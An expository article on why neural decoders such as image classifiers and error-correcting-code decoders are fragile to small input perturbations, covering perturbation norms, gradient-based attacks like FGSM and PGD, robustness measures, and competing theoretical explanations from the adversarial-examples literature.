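# Why neural decoders are fragile to small input perturbations

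## What a neural decoder does and how fragility is measured

A neural decoder is a neural network that takes a list of numbers and estimates the information they carry. For example, a decoder can estimate a label such as "dog" from a photograph, a codeword from a noisy radio signal, a hidden message from a doctored picture, an image of a patient's body from a scanner's raw measurements, or the movement a person intends to make from recordings of brain activity.

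Researchers who work on error-correcting codes use the term "neural decoder" more narrowly. *CrossMPT* (2024), which describes one such decoder, uses it for networks that remove errors from a received codeword. *FM-Receiver* (2026) describes the task for wireless links. A sender adds redundancy to a message of *k* bits to make a longer codeword of *n* bits. The channel adds noise, and the decoder tries to recover the original codeword from the noisy one.

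A classifier, meaning a network whose output is a label, does the same kind of work and so counts as a decoder. If a dog is photographed, the pixel values depend on the dog, the light, the pose and the background, and the classifier works back from the pixels to the label "dog". The two tasks differ in scale, since a code with 48 message bits has about 280 trillion codewords, whereas an image classifier may choose among ten labels or a thousand. They also differ in how well people understand the noise. Engineers can write down a formula for the noise of an idealised radio channel and use it to say what the best possible decoder would answer, but nobody has such a formula for photographs of dogs.

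A decoder is fragile if a small change to its input, called a perturbation, can cause a large change in its output. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had shown by 2004 that small changes could defeat the simple linear classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks.

### Layers, weights and the gradient

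The input dimension, *d*, is the number of values in the input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

The network passes these values through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. For a whole layer this gives

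$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers that the layer receives, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the list of constants and $h$ the list that goes on to the next layer. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier its output is the logit vector, which holds one raw score per class. A further formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

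The ReLU makes the network nonlinear. Without it, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Each ReLU bends only at zero, so if a change to the input is too small to push any unit's sum across zero, the network's output changes by exactly a weighted sum of the input changes. Local linearity is the slightly looser property that, near a given input, the network behaves almost like a weighted sum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that designers chose such units because near-linear networks are easier to train.

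The gradient lists the rates at which an output $f$ changes as each input value changes. It also predicts the effect of a small perturbation $\delta$:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right), \qquad f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta.$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The prediction is exact for a weighted sum, but for a network it holds only near the original input, where the network is close to linear.

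Training also relies on gradients. A loss function measures how far the output is from the correct one, and training changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. This takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network calculates how fast the loss changes with each input value, even when there are 150,528 of them.

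### What counts as small

A norm is a measure of a perturbation's size. Two are in common use. The Euclidean norm is the perturbation's length, and the max norm is its largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

Adding 0.1 to each value of the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.7) is a perturbation with a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of about 0.173. Adding about 0.173 to only the first value gives the same Euclidean norm but a max norm of about 0.173. A limit of 0.1 on the max norm would therefore allow the first perturbation but not the second, while a limit on the Euclidean norm would allow both or neither.

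The difference between the two measures grows with the number of inputs. A change of 0.1 to every value has a Euclidean norm of 0.1 × √*d*, or about 39 for an image with 150,528 values, while the max norm is still 0.1. The usual limits reflect this only roughly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by robustness, sets a max-norm limit of 8/255 for small colour images whose values run from 0 to 1, and a separate Euclidean limit of 0.5. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on all 3,072 values has a Euclidean norm of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. So a claim that a decoder withstands "small" perturbations means little without the norm and the limit. For radio signals, a relative limit makes more sense. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues,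 2026) allows a perturbation up to a fixed fraction of the received signal's Euclidean norm.

Both norms are proxies for whether a perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged, and Croce and colleagues use limits chosen with that in mind. They also grant that resistance to norm-limited perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For example, slightly rotating an image of a dog can change it by a large norm, even though it still shows a dog.

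### Random, input-specific and universal perturbations

The baseline is a random perturbation, which has a fixed size and a direction chosen without regard to the decoder. Any change to a signal disturbs it somewhat, so only a comparison at equal size can separate the harm caused by a perturbation's size from the harm caused by its direction.

An adversarial perturbation is shaped to change the decoder's output as much as possible for its size. Most are input-specific, meaning that each is computed for one particular image or signal. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that works when added to most inputs. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, make the same distinction between "image-specific" and "universal" attacks. For any given input, the best input-specific perturbation changes the output at least as much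 as any universal one of the same size, because the universal pattern is among the candidates. But a universal pattern can be applied without knowing the input. Lei and colleagues note that persistent interference or a distortion in the receiver's hardware could have this form.

The vocabulary comes from computer security, but there need not be an attacker. Most of the searches assume complete knowledge of the network and its weights, which few real attackers have. NIST says this case is still worth studying because it tests a system against the worst that could happen. A hospital scanner may never be attacked, but the worst case is still an upper limit on the effect an unlucky disturbance could have.

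### Searching along the gradient

The simplest search takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input and move every input value by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

Among all perturbations with a max norm of $\varepsilon$, this one raises the loss most if the network is locally linear. Under a Euclidean limit, the best step is instead the gradient scaled to length $\varepsilon$, because it makes larger changes to the inputs that affect the loss more.

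Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to a three-value input is (2, −1, 2) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The max-norm step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. The gradient has length 3, so the Euclidean step is roughly (0.067, −0.033, 0.067), with a predicted rise of 0.3. The signs of a random perturbation match those of the gradient only by chance, so its effects on the loss partly cancel, and the predicted rise is zero on average.

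One large step can miss, because the gradient at the starting point may no longer describe the network at the end of the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big).$$

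Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the result back within the allowed distance of the original input. Under the max norm, it trims any change larger than $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer. The search can therefore improve the perturbation over many steps while keeping its size within $\varepsilon$. It often starts from a random point inside the allowed region, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the repeated steps and random starts with making the search much more effective than a single step.

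The same procedure yields a universal perturbation if each step follows the gradient averaged over many inputs. Decoders for error-correcting codes contain hard operations, such as reducing a received value to its sign, at which the gradient is zero or erratic. Lei and colleagues therefore average the gradients from several copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.

### Measures of error

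The standard measure for a classifier is robust accuracy, which is in principle the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the stated size. An input that it mislabels without any perturbation counts as a failure, so a network that gives every input the same label gets no credit for being stable on the inputs it gets wrong.

No one can try every perturbation, and Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead run the strongest searches they have and count the correctly classified inputs for which they find no harmful perturbation. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly and a search finds a harmful perturbation for 40 of those 95, the measured robust accuracy is 55%. For the remaining 55 images, either no harmful perturbation exists or the search missed it. A better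 search can lower the measured value but can't raise it, so that value is an upper bound on the true one, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also stress in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

A classifier can look much more robust than it is, because the search for a damaging perturbation can fail without any sign of trouble. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes one way this happens. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, and it makes the classifier look robust without changing its answers. NIST describes a history of published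 defences that stronger attacks later broke.

In response, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four searches, one of which uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. Certified methods prove for some inputs that no harmful perturbation exists, which gives a lower bound on robustness, but this bound is often far below the true value. Many papers on universal perturbations instead report the fooling rate, the percentage of perturbed images that the network gets wrong.

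Communications engineers measure decoding errors with the bit error rate, which is the share of message bits decoded wrongly, and the frame error rate, which is the share of codewords with at least one wrong bit. Suppose a receiver decodes 1,000 codewords with 48 message bits each and gets 12 bits wrong. The bit error rate is 12 in 48,000, or 0.025%. The frame error rate is 1.2% if the wrong bits fall in 12 different codewords, and 0.1% if they all fall in one.

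When the output is an image or a continuous signal, there may be no sharp line between right and wrong. The natural measure is then the amplification factor, the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change:

$$\frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

The largest value of this factor over all inputs and perturbations is the Lipschitz constant. A decoder that has to tell two nearly identical inputs apart must amplify the difference between them, so a large factor is not always a fault.

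### Candidate explanations, and what "inherent" could mean

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this fragility was first explained by the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A highly nonlinear function can change abruptly between neighbouring points, so inputs that produce wrong answers could lie close to every ordinary input. If this explanation is right, a purely linear decoder should be robust.

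Goodfellow and colleagues attribute fragility to the number of inputs instead. If thousands of tiny changes all push the output in the same direction, they add up to a large change, even without nonlinearity. Linear decoders should therefore be fragile too, and more so as the number of inputs grows. Researchers dispute whether trained networks are linear enough for this to explain their fragility, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that they are not.

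The third possible explanation is that the network responds more to the perturbation than to the input. A perturbation can be far weaker than the image or signal it is added to and still match the network's weights much better. The output for the two together would then resemble the output for the perturbation alone. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a linear version of this, which they call "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. If this explanation is right for deep networks, one fixed perturbation should work on most inputs.

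These explanations can overlap, since a faint pattern that matches the weights gets its strength from being spread over many inputs. Salvatore and colleagues also list another explanation, that networks rely on features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb.

Whichever account is right, it doesn't settle whether the fragility is inherent, a word people use in different senses. In the strongest sense, every decoder for the task is fragile, including the best possible one. If a received signal lies almost halfway between two codewords, a slight nudge will change any sensible decoder's output, so the best decoder's fragility depends on how many signals lie there. In a narrower sense, every neural network is fragile at the task, although some other decoder is not. In the weakest sense, only networks trained in the usual way are fragile, and a different procedure, such as adversarial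 training on perturbed inputs, could remove the fragility.

Whether every neural network is fragile may depend on whether we count networks that nobody could feasibly train. Goodfellow and colleagues cite a theorem that a network with enough units can approximate practically any function as closely as desired. So if a robust decoder exists, some network approximates it, but it may be infeasible to find that network. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are fragile: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. In the second and third cases, every network anyone could feasibly train would be fragile, even if a robust one exists.

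The three meanings also require different evidence. A single robust decoder of any kind refutes the strongest claim for its task, and a single robust network that someone has trained refutes the claim about networks. Finding another fragile network produced by ordinary training is consistent with all three.

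## A weighted sum over thousands of inputs

The simplest neural decoder has no hidden layers. It puts a single weighted sum of its inputs, called the score, through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Statisticians call this logistic regression. A positive score gives a probability above one half, so the decoder outputs "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" if it is below. The score is an exact weighted sum, so a short calculation gives the worst perturbation without a search.

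### Matched signs and random signs

Under a max-norm limit of $\varepsilon$, the perturbation that lowers the score most has the opposite sign to the weight at every input, so each input lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. With random signs most of these contributions cancel, and the typical size of the shift is the square root of their summed squares:

$$|\Delta s|_{\text{matched}} = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|, \qquad |\Delta s|_{\text{random}} \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i^2}.$$

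When all the weights have the same size $m$, the matched shift is $\varepsilon m d$ and the random shift is typically $\varepsilon m\sqrt{d}$, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose a decoder has 10,000 inputs of typical size 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and its score is 2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88. Changing every input by 0.04 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.04 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 4, to −2, and the probability falls to 0.12. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the score typically shifts by 0.04 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.04, and the probability stays within about half a percentage point of 0.88. Random changes would typically have to be about 2 per input, twice the size of the inputs, to shift the score by 2.

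The factor of 100 in this example depends on the weights being equal. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, point out that if a list of *d* weights has a Euclidean length of 1, the sum of their absolute values can lie between 1 and √*d*. The weights in the example have length 1 and a sum of 100, the largest possible. If one weight were 1 and all the others 0, a matched change of 0.04 would shift the score by only 0.04, the same as a random one. Nayebi and Ganguli also drew lists of 20,000 random weights. When a few weights were large and most were near zero, the perturbation needed to change the answer was up to about 40% larger, relative to the input, than with normally distributed weights.

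If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, unequal weights give no such protection. The shortest perturbation that changes the answer points along the weight vector, and a random perturbation in *d* dimensions has only about 1/√*d* of its length in that direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers tolerate random noise about √*d* times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to an attacker who can only combine *m* randomly chosen directions, and who therefore needs a perturbation about √(*d*/*m*) times as large as the smallest one. In the example, the shortest harmful perturbation has length 2 and the input has length 100. An attacker restricted to 400 random directions would need a length of about 10, a tenth of the input's.

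### The discovery in deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that deep image classifiers had the kind of fragility already known from linear spam filters. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, to label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches by making changes that were hard to see.

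They took more detailed measurements on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each and pixel values from 0 to 1. Two small networks with sigmoid units misclassified every training image after adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the images for one network and 4.3% for the other.

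Szegedy and colleagues described a deep network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input. They suggested that the harmful inputs form "pockets" so rare that test images never fall into them, yet so densely spread that one lies near every test image. They compared these inputs to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is practically never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they did not understand the matter deeply.

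Some of their results suggest that strong nonlinearity is unnecessary. They also tested a softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to several classes by computing one weighted sum for each. It needed an average distortion of 0.062, against 0.058 and 0.065 for the two sigmoid networks. The linear classifier got 7.4% of the test images wrong and the networks only about 1.6%, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it clearly shows that hidden layers were not required.

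Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a perturbation. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so any amplification in such a layer has to come from the weights. The limits for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplied together they allow a perturbation to grow almost 800,000 times. As the researchers warn, such a limit doesn't prove that harmful perturbations exist, since the perturbation that one layer amplifies most may not produce the one that the next layer amplifies most.

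### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation on the matched shift $\varepsilon m d$, which grows with the number of inputs even if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. Digital images usually store each value in 8 bits and discard differences below 1/255 of the range, so a decoder should ignore changes that small. With enough inputs, however, these changes can add up to a large shift in a linear decoder's output. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks fail in the same way because they are also close to linear near a given input.

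"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this with the single-step search, which is exact for logistic regression. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s on MNIST had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when each pixel was changed by 0.25 in the direction set by the sign of its weight. Changes of the same size gave a softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% on all ten digits. A maxout network, built from piecewise linear units, got 89.4% wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on photographs, the paper shows an image whose label changed after a step of 0.007 per value, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

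A change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or blank paper, and that people can easily read the changed digits. The experiment shows that the decoders fail on digits people can read, but it doesn't show that tiny changes are enough to make them fail on this task.

The evidence against isolated pockets is stronger. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image steadily along the direction given by the gradient signs, the maxout network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change to move the images completely out of the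 region of wrong answers. The harmful regions are therefore wide, so the comparison with rational numbers fails.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained maxout networks on randomly perturbed images. Training with two kinds of random noise left the error rate on single-step adversarial images at 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as without noise. Training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise was less effective because it hardly changes the weighted sum, so training has little to correct.

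Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the wrong answers that different decoders gave. They made adversarial images for a maxout network and tested a softmax classifier on them. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored template and is much less linear, the match with the maxout network was 54.3%. They conclude that a significant share of the mistakes, but not all, is consistent with a common linear component.

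### What the sigmoid contributes

The sigmoid does not affect how far the score moves, so the shift of 4 in the worked example comes entirely from the weighted sum. That shift takes the score across zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, so the answer changes from a fairly confident "yes" to a fairly confident "no". If the clean score had been 10, the same perturbation would have lowered it to 6 and left the probability above 0.99.

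*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which changes of 0.5 per pixel raise the probability of a class from 12% to 82%. These probabilities correspond to scores of about −2 and about 1.5 before the sigmoid.

The nonlinearity turns a gradual shift in the score into an abrupt change of decision. If the decoder output the score itself, for instance as an estimate of some physical quantity, the perturbation would change the output by 4 from any starting point, with no threshold at which the answer flipped.

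### When the useful signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the derivation accounts for growth in the adversarial shift but not in the clean score. If the number of inputs *d* increases while the typical weights and pixel values stay the same, both grow in proportion to *d*. Their ratio, which determines whether the answer changes, therefore stays constant.

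In the worked example, if every input of size 1 had the same sign as its weight, the score would be 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The score is only 2 because most of the contributions cancel, leaving an average signal of 0.02 per input in the direction of the weights. Changing every input by 0.02 against the sign of its weight reduces the score to zero, and a change of 0.04 reverses it. With a million inputs and the same average signal, the clean score would be 200 and a change of 0.04 would shift it by 400, so the answer would flip at the same $\varepsilon$. The decoder is fragile because its average signal per input is only 2% of the size of a typical input.

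Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They trained a linear support vector machine, a standard method for choosing the weights of a linear classifier, on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifiers get 99% of the test digits wrong, they needed perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Because enlarging an image adds pixels without adding information, this suggests that increasing the number of inputs has almost no effect by itself on the per-pixel change needed.

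They also built a task on which a linear decoder isn't fragile at all. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, giving 10,000 inputs, as in the worked example. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier ignored the left half and weighted the pixels in the right half about equally. The smallest perturbation that leaves the classifier undecided turns the right half grey, which would leave people undecided too.

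The number of inputs still matters, because it determines how faint a signal a decoder can use. Suppose that in the worked example the rest of each input varies independently with a typical size of 1. The score then typically varies by 0.01 × 100 = 1 around its average of 2, and the decoder is right about 98% of the time. The same accuracy would require a signal of 0.2 per input with 100 inputs, but only 0.002 with a million. The matched change that reverses the answer shrinks at the same rate. A large *d* therefore makes it possible to decode very faint signals accurately, although it doesn't force the signal to be faint. A decoder that relies on a faint signal can be overturned by a similarly faint change.

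Whether the reversed answer is a mistake depends on the task. If the two classes differ only by this faint pattern, a matched change of 0.04 turns an average member of one class into an average member of the other, and even the best possible decoder would change its answer. This is consistent with Tanay and Griffin's strict definition, under which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples if reflecting each class across its decision boundary produces the other class. A person would probably see no difference between the inputs, but would also be unable to do the task. The fragility is a defect if the classes also differ in some stronger way that the decoder fails to use.

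### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin offer their own explanation of how a decoder can neglect a strong difference. Imagine a task with only two inputs, where $x_1$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and $x_2$ is always 0. A decoder with the score $x_1$ and one with the score $x_1 + 100x_2$ both get everything right. Changing the first decoder's answer requires a change of more than 1 in $x_1$, but a change of slightly more than 0.01 in $x_2$ can change the second's. The two decoders give identical scores on ordinary test data, because $x_2$ never varies in it.

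The second decoder's boundary, where the score is zero, has tilted until it lies almost alongside the data. Tanay and Griffin show that this can happen whenever the data vary very little in some direction. In one of their calculations, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the label of just 0.2% of the inputs but brings the boundary roughly six times closer to a typical input.

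A tilted boundary can therefore explain why the adversarial perturbation is so small, even in a decoder with only two inputs. With so few inputs, however, random noise would often cause errors too. With thousands, only a tiny part of a random perturbation's length lies in the sensitive direction, which is why random perturbations as long as the adversarial one do so little.

Ordinary training can tilt a boundary by overfitting, or fitting the weights to accidents of the training set. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white task with pure noise, so no classifier could achieve an error rate below 2.5% on new images. They then trained two linear classifiers. One had suitable regularisation, which limits how closely the weights can follow the training data. Its weights deviated by about 3 degrees from the difference between the two class averages, and only large,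 visible changes altered its answers. The other had no regularisation and learned to reproduce even the labels assigned to the noise images. Its weights deviated by about 87 degrees, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations could change its answers. Both classifiers were linear and had 10,000 inputs, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference.

On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation in seven steps raised the angle from about 4 to 83 degrees. The test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so some tilt improves accuracy, and a designer who wants the lowest error rate has to accept the fragility that comes with that tilt. Further tilt only fits the training set more closely.

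Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem, but they didn't test any. They also admit that nobody knew how to regularise them effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

One difficulty for this view is that perturbations made for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST, then took perturbations made for a network trained on one half, enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel, and tested them on a network trained on the other. The second network misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size. If each boundary were tilted by chance features of its own training set, the perturbations should hardly transfer. They could still transfer if both halves lack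 variation in the same directions, so the result weakens the overfitting account more than it weakens the idea of tilting.

### Are less linear decoders more robust?

If excessive linearity causes this fragility, less linear decoders should resist perturbations better. Results from the RBF network partly support this. Single-step perturbations of 0.25 per pixel made it misclassify 55.4% of the MNIST test images, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with similar units, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist perturbations had a high error rate even on its training data.

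Other comparisons are evidence against the linear explanation. Tabacof and Valle found that on MNIST a logistic classifier seemed more robust than a deep convolutional network, although its error rate on clean digits was about 7.5% against the network's 0.8%. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, say the linear explanation can't fully account for why less linear classifiers aren't more robust. They add that people have trained reasonably robust networks with many inputs, which also counts against blaming dimension alone.

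Nayebi and Ganguli seemed to have found a strongly nonlinear network that was robust. They trained networks so that most units operated on the flat parts of their activation functions, where a small change in input barely changes the output. Under single-step perturbations of 0.25 on MNIST, their network with sigmoid units kept 94.4% accuracy, while an ordinary one fell to 0%.

In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained similar networks and found that the search had failed because the computed gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images. Once they calculated the gradients in a more stable way, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7% for sigmoid units and from 98.0% to 8.4% for ReLUs. They didn't have the original code, so they couldn't be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way.

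Robust networks tend to be more linear than ordinary ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes between nearby inputs. They then penalised curvature directly, without adversarial training, and obtained similar robustness. Qin, Martens and Gowal (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained networks to behave more linearly around each training image and reached 47% accuracy on ImageNet under perturbations of up to 4/255, a record at the time. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured a normalised curvature more than a thousand times lower in two robustly trained networks than in an ordinarily trained one.

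*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* argues against the linear explanation using the points where a network's output bends. The output bent between images and their adversarial versions, and it bent more often along the adversarial direction than along random ones. This rules out exact linearity over the whole step. But an output with many slight bends can still be close to a straight line, and the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues only requires the output to be approximately linear.

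The robust networks are harder to reconcile with the claim that linearity itself causes the fragility. A linear decoder withstands every change of up to $\varepsilon$ per input as long as its clean score is further from zero than $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$. The decoder in the black-and-white task easily meets this condition for small $\varepsilon$, but the one in the worked example, which is also linear, fails it once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.02. Linearity explains how thousands of small changes add up and why a single gradient step finds them, but the damage depends on how steep the score is compared with its distance from zero.

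## Deep networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random and it has learned nothing from data. If small perturbations can already change its output substantially, the cause must lie in its architecture and the size of its initial weights. Because an untrained network hasn't learned to give correct answers, researchers test whether a perturbation flips the sign of a single output, rather than whether it causes an error.

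In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that deep networks are fragile in this sense. They consider a network with $\ell$ hidden layers, one output and no added constants, which are usually called biases:

$$f(x) = W_{\ell+1}\,\sigma(W_\ell\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots)), \qquad \sigma(t)=\max(0,t).$$

Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its variance is one divided by the number of values the layer receives, which keeps signals at roughly the same scale throughout the network. For any fixed input except zero, one step along the gradient very probably reverses the output's sign. The ratio of the step's length to the input's length is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

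The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, and its constants grow exponentially with that number. It also requires the narrowest layer, counting the input as a layer, to be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Widths can still vary considerably from one layer to the next, but the exponent used in the proof is 240 times the number of hidden layers, and no network that anyone could build would meet that condition. The theorem therefore describes what happens as the layers grow wider without limit.

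### Why one gradient step is enough

If the output changed at a constant rate along the gradient, it would reach zero after a distance of $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. The proof shows that the gradient barely changes within a distance of that order:

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+v)\| \ll \|\nabla f(x)\| \quad\text{whenever}\quad \|v\|\lesssim \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

Suppose the output is 0.8 and the gradient has length 1. If the network were linear, a step of length 1.6 against the gradient would take the output to −0.8. If the gradient instead changes by at most a tenth of its length along the way, the output falls by between 1.44 and 1.76. It ends between −0.64 and −0.96, so its sign still changes.

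A ReLU network doesn't obviously meet this smoothness condition, because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. But in a wide network, each unit contributes little, and few units switch during a short step. For an input with 3,072 values, a perpendicular perturbation 1/√3,072 times as long turns the input by about 1 degree. The chance that a random unit switches is this angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the perturbation's direction is independent of the weights, but the gradient depends on them. Bartlett and colleagues therefore had to bound the change in the gradient for all nearby points at once, which takes up most of the proof.

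### The distance to a sign change

A short derivation gives the typical distance. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output of every layer, so the network's output changes in a straight line as the input grows or shrinks. It follows that

$$f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x = \|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta, \qquad \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta| \approx \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d},$$

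where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the input. If the two directions are unrelated, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The distance to a sign change is then about 1.8% of the input's length for 3,072 inputs and 0.26% for 150,528.

The first equation is exact for any ReLU network without biases, wherever the gradient exists. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed input and random weights, the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. The two percentages are estimates because they assume the network is exactly linear all the way to the sign change, which the theorem justifies only up to a constant factor that depends on depth.

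The quantity $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is the root-mean-square size of the input values. If pixel values are typically 0.5, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 0.5 at either image size, which is also RobustBench's limit for small images. Spread over 150,528 values, it amounts to about 0.0013 per value, a third of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. A random perturbation would have to be about as long as the input to shift the output as far.

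*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) points out that a single weighted sum with random weights requires an adversarial perturbation of the same order. Hidden layers and ReLUs in these networks therefore neither cause the fragility nor protect against it.

### Other widths, activations and architectures

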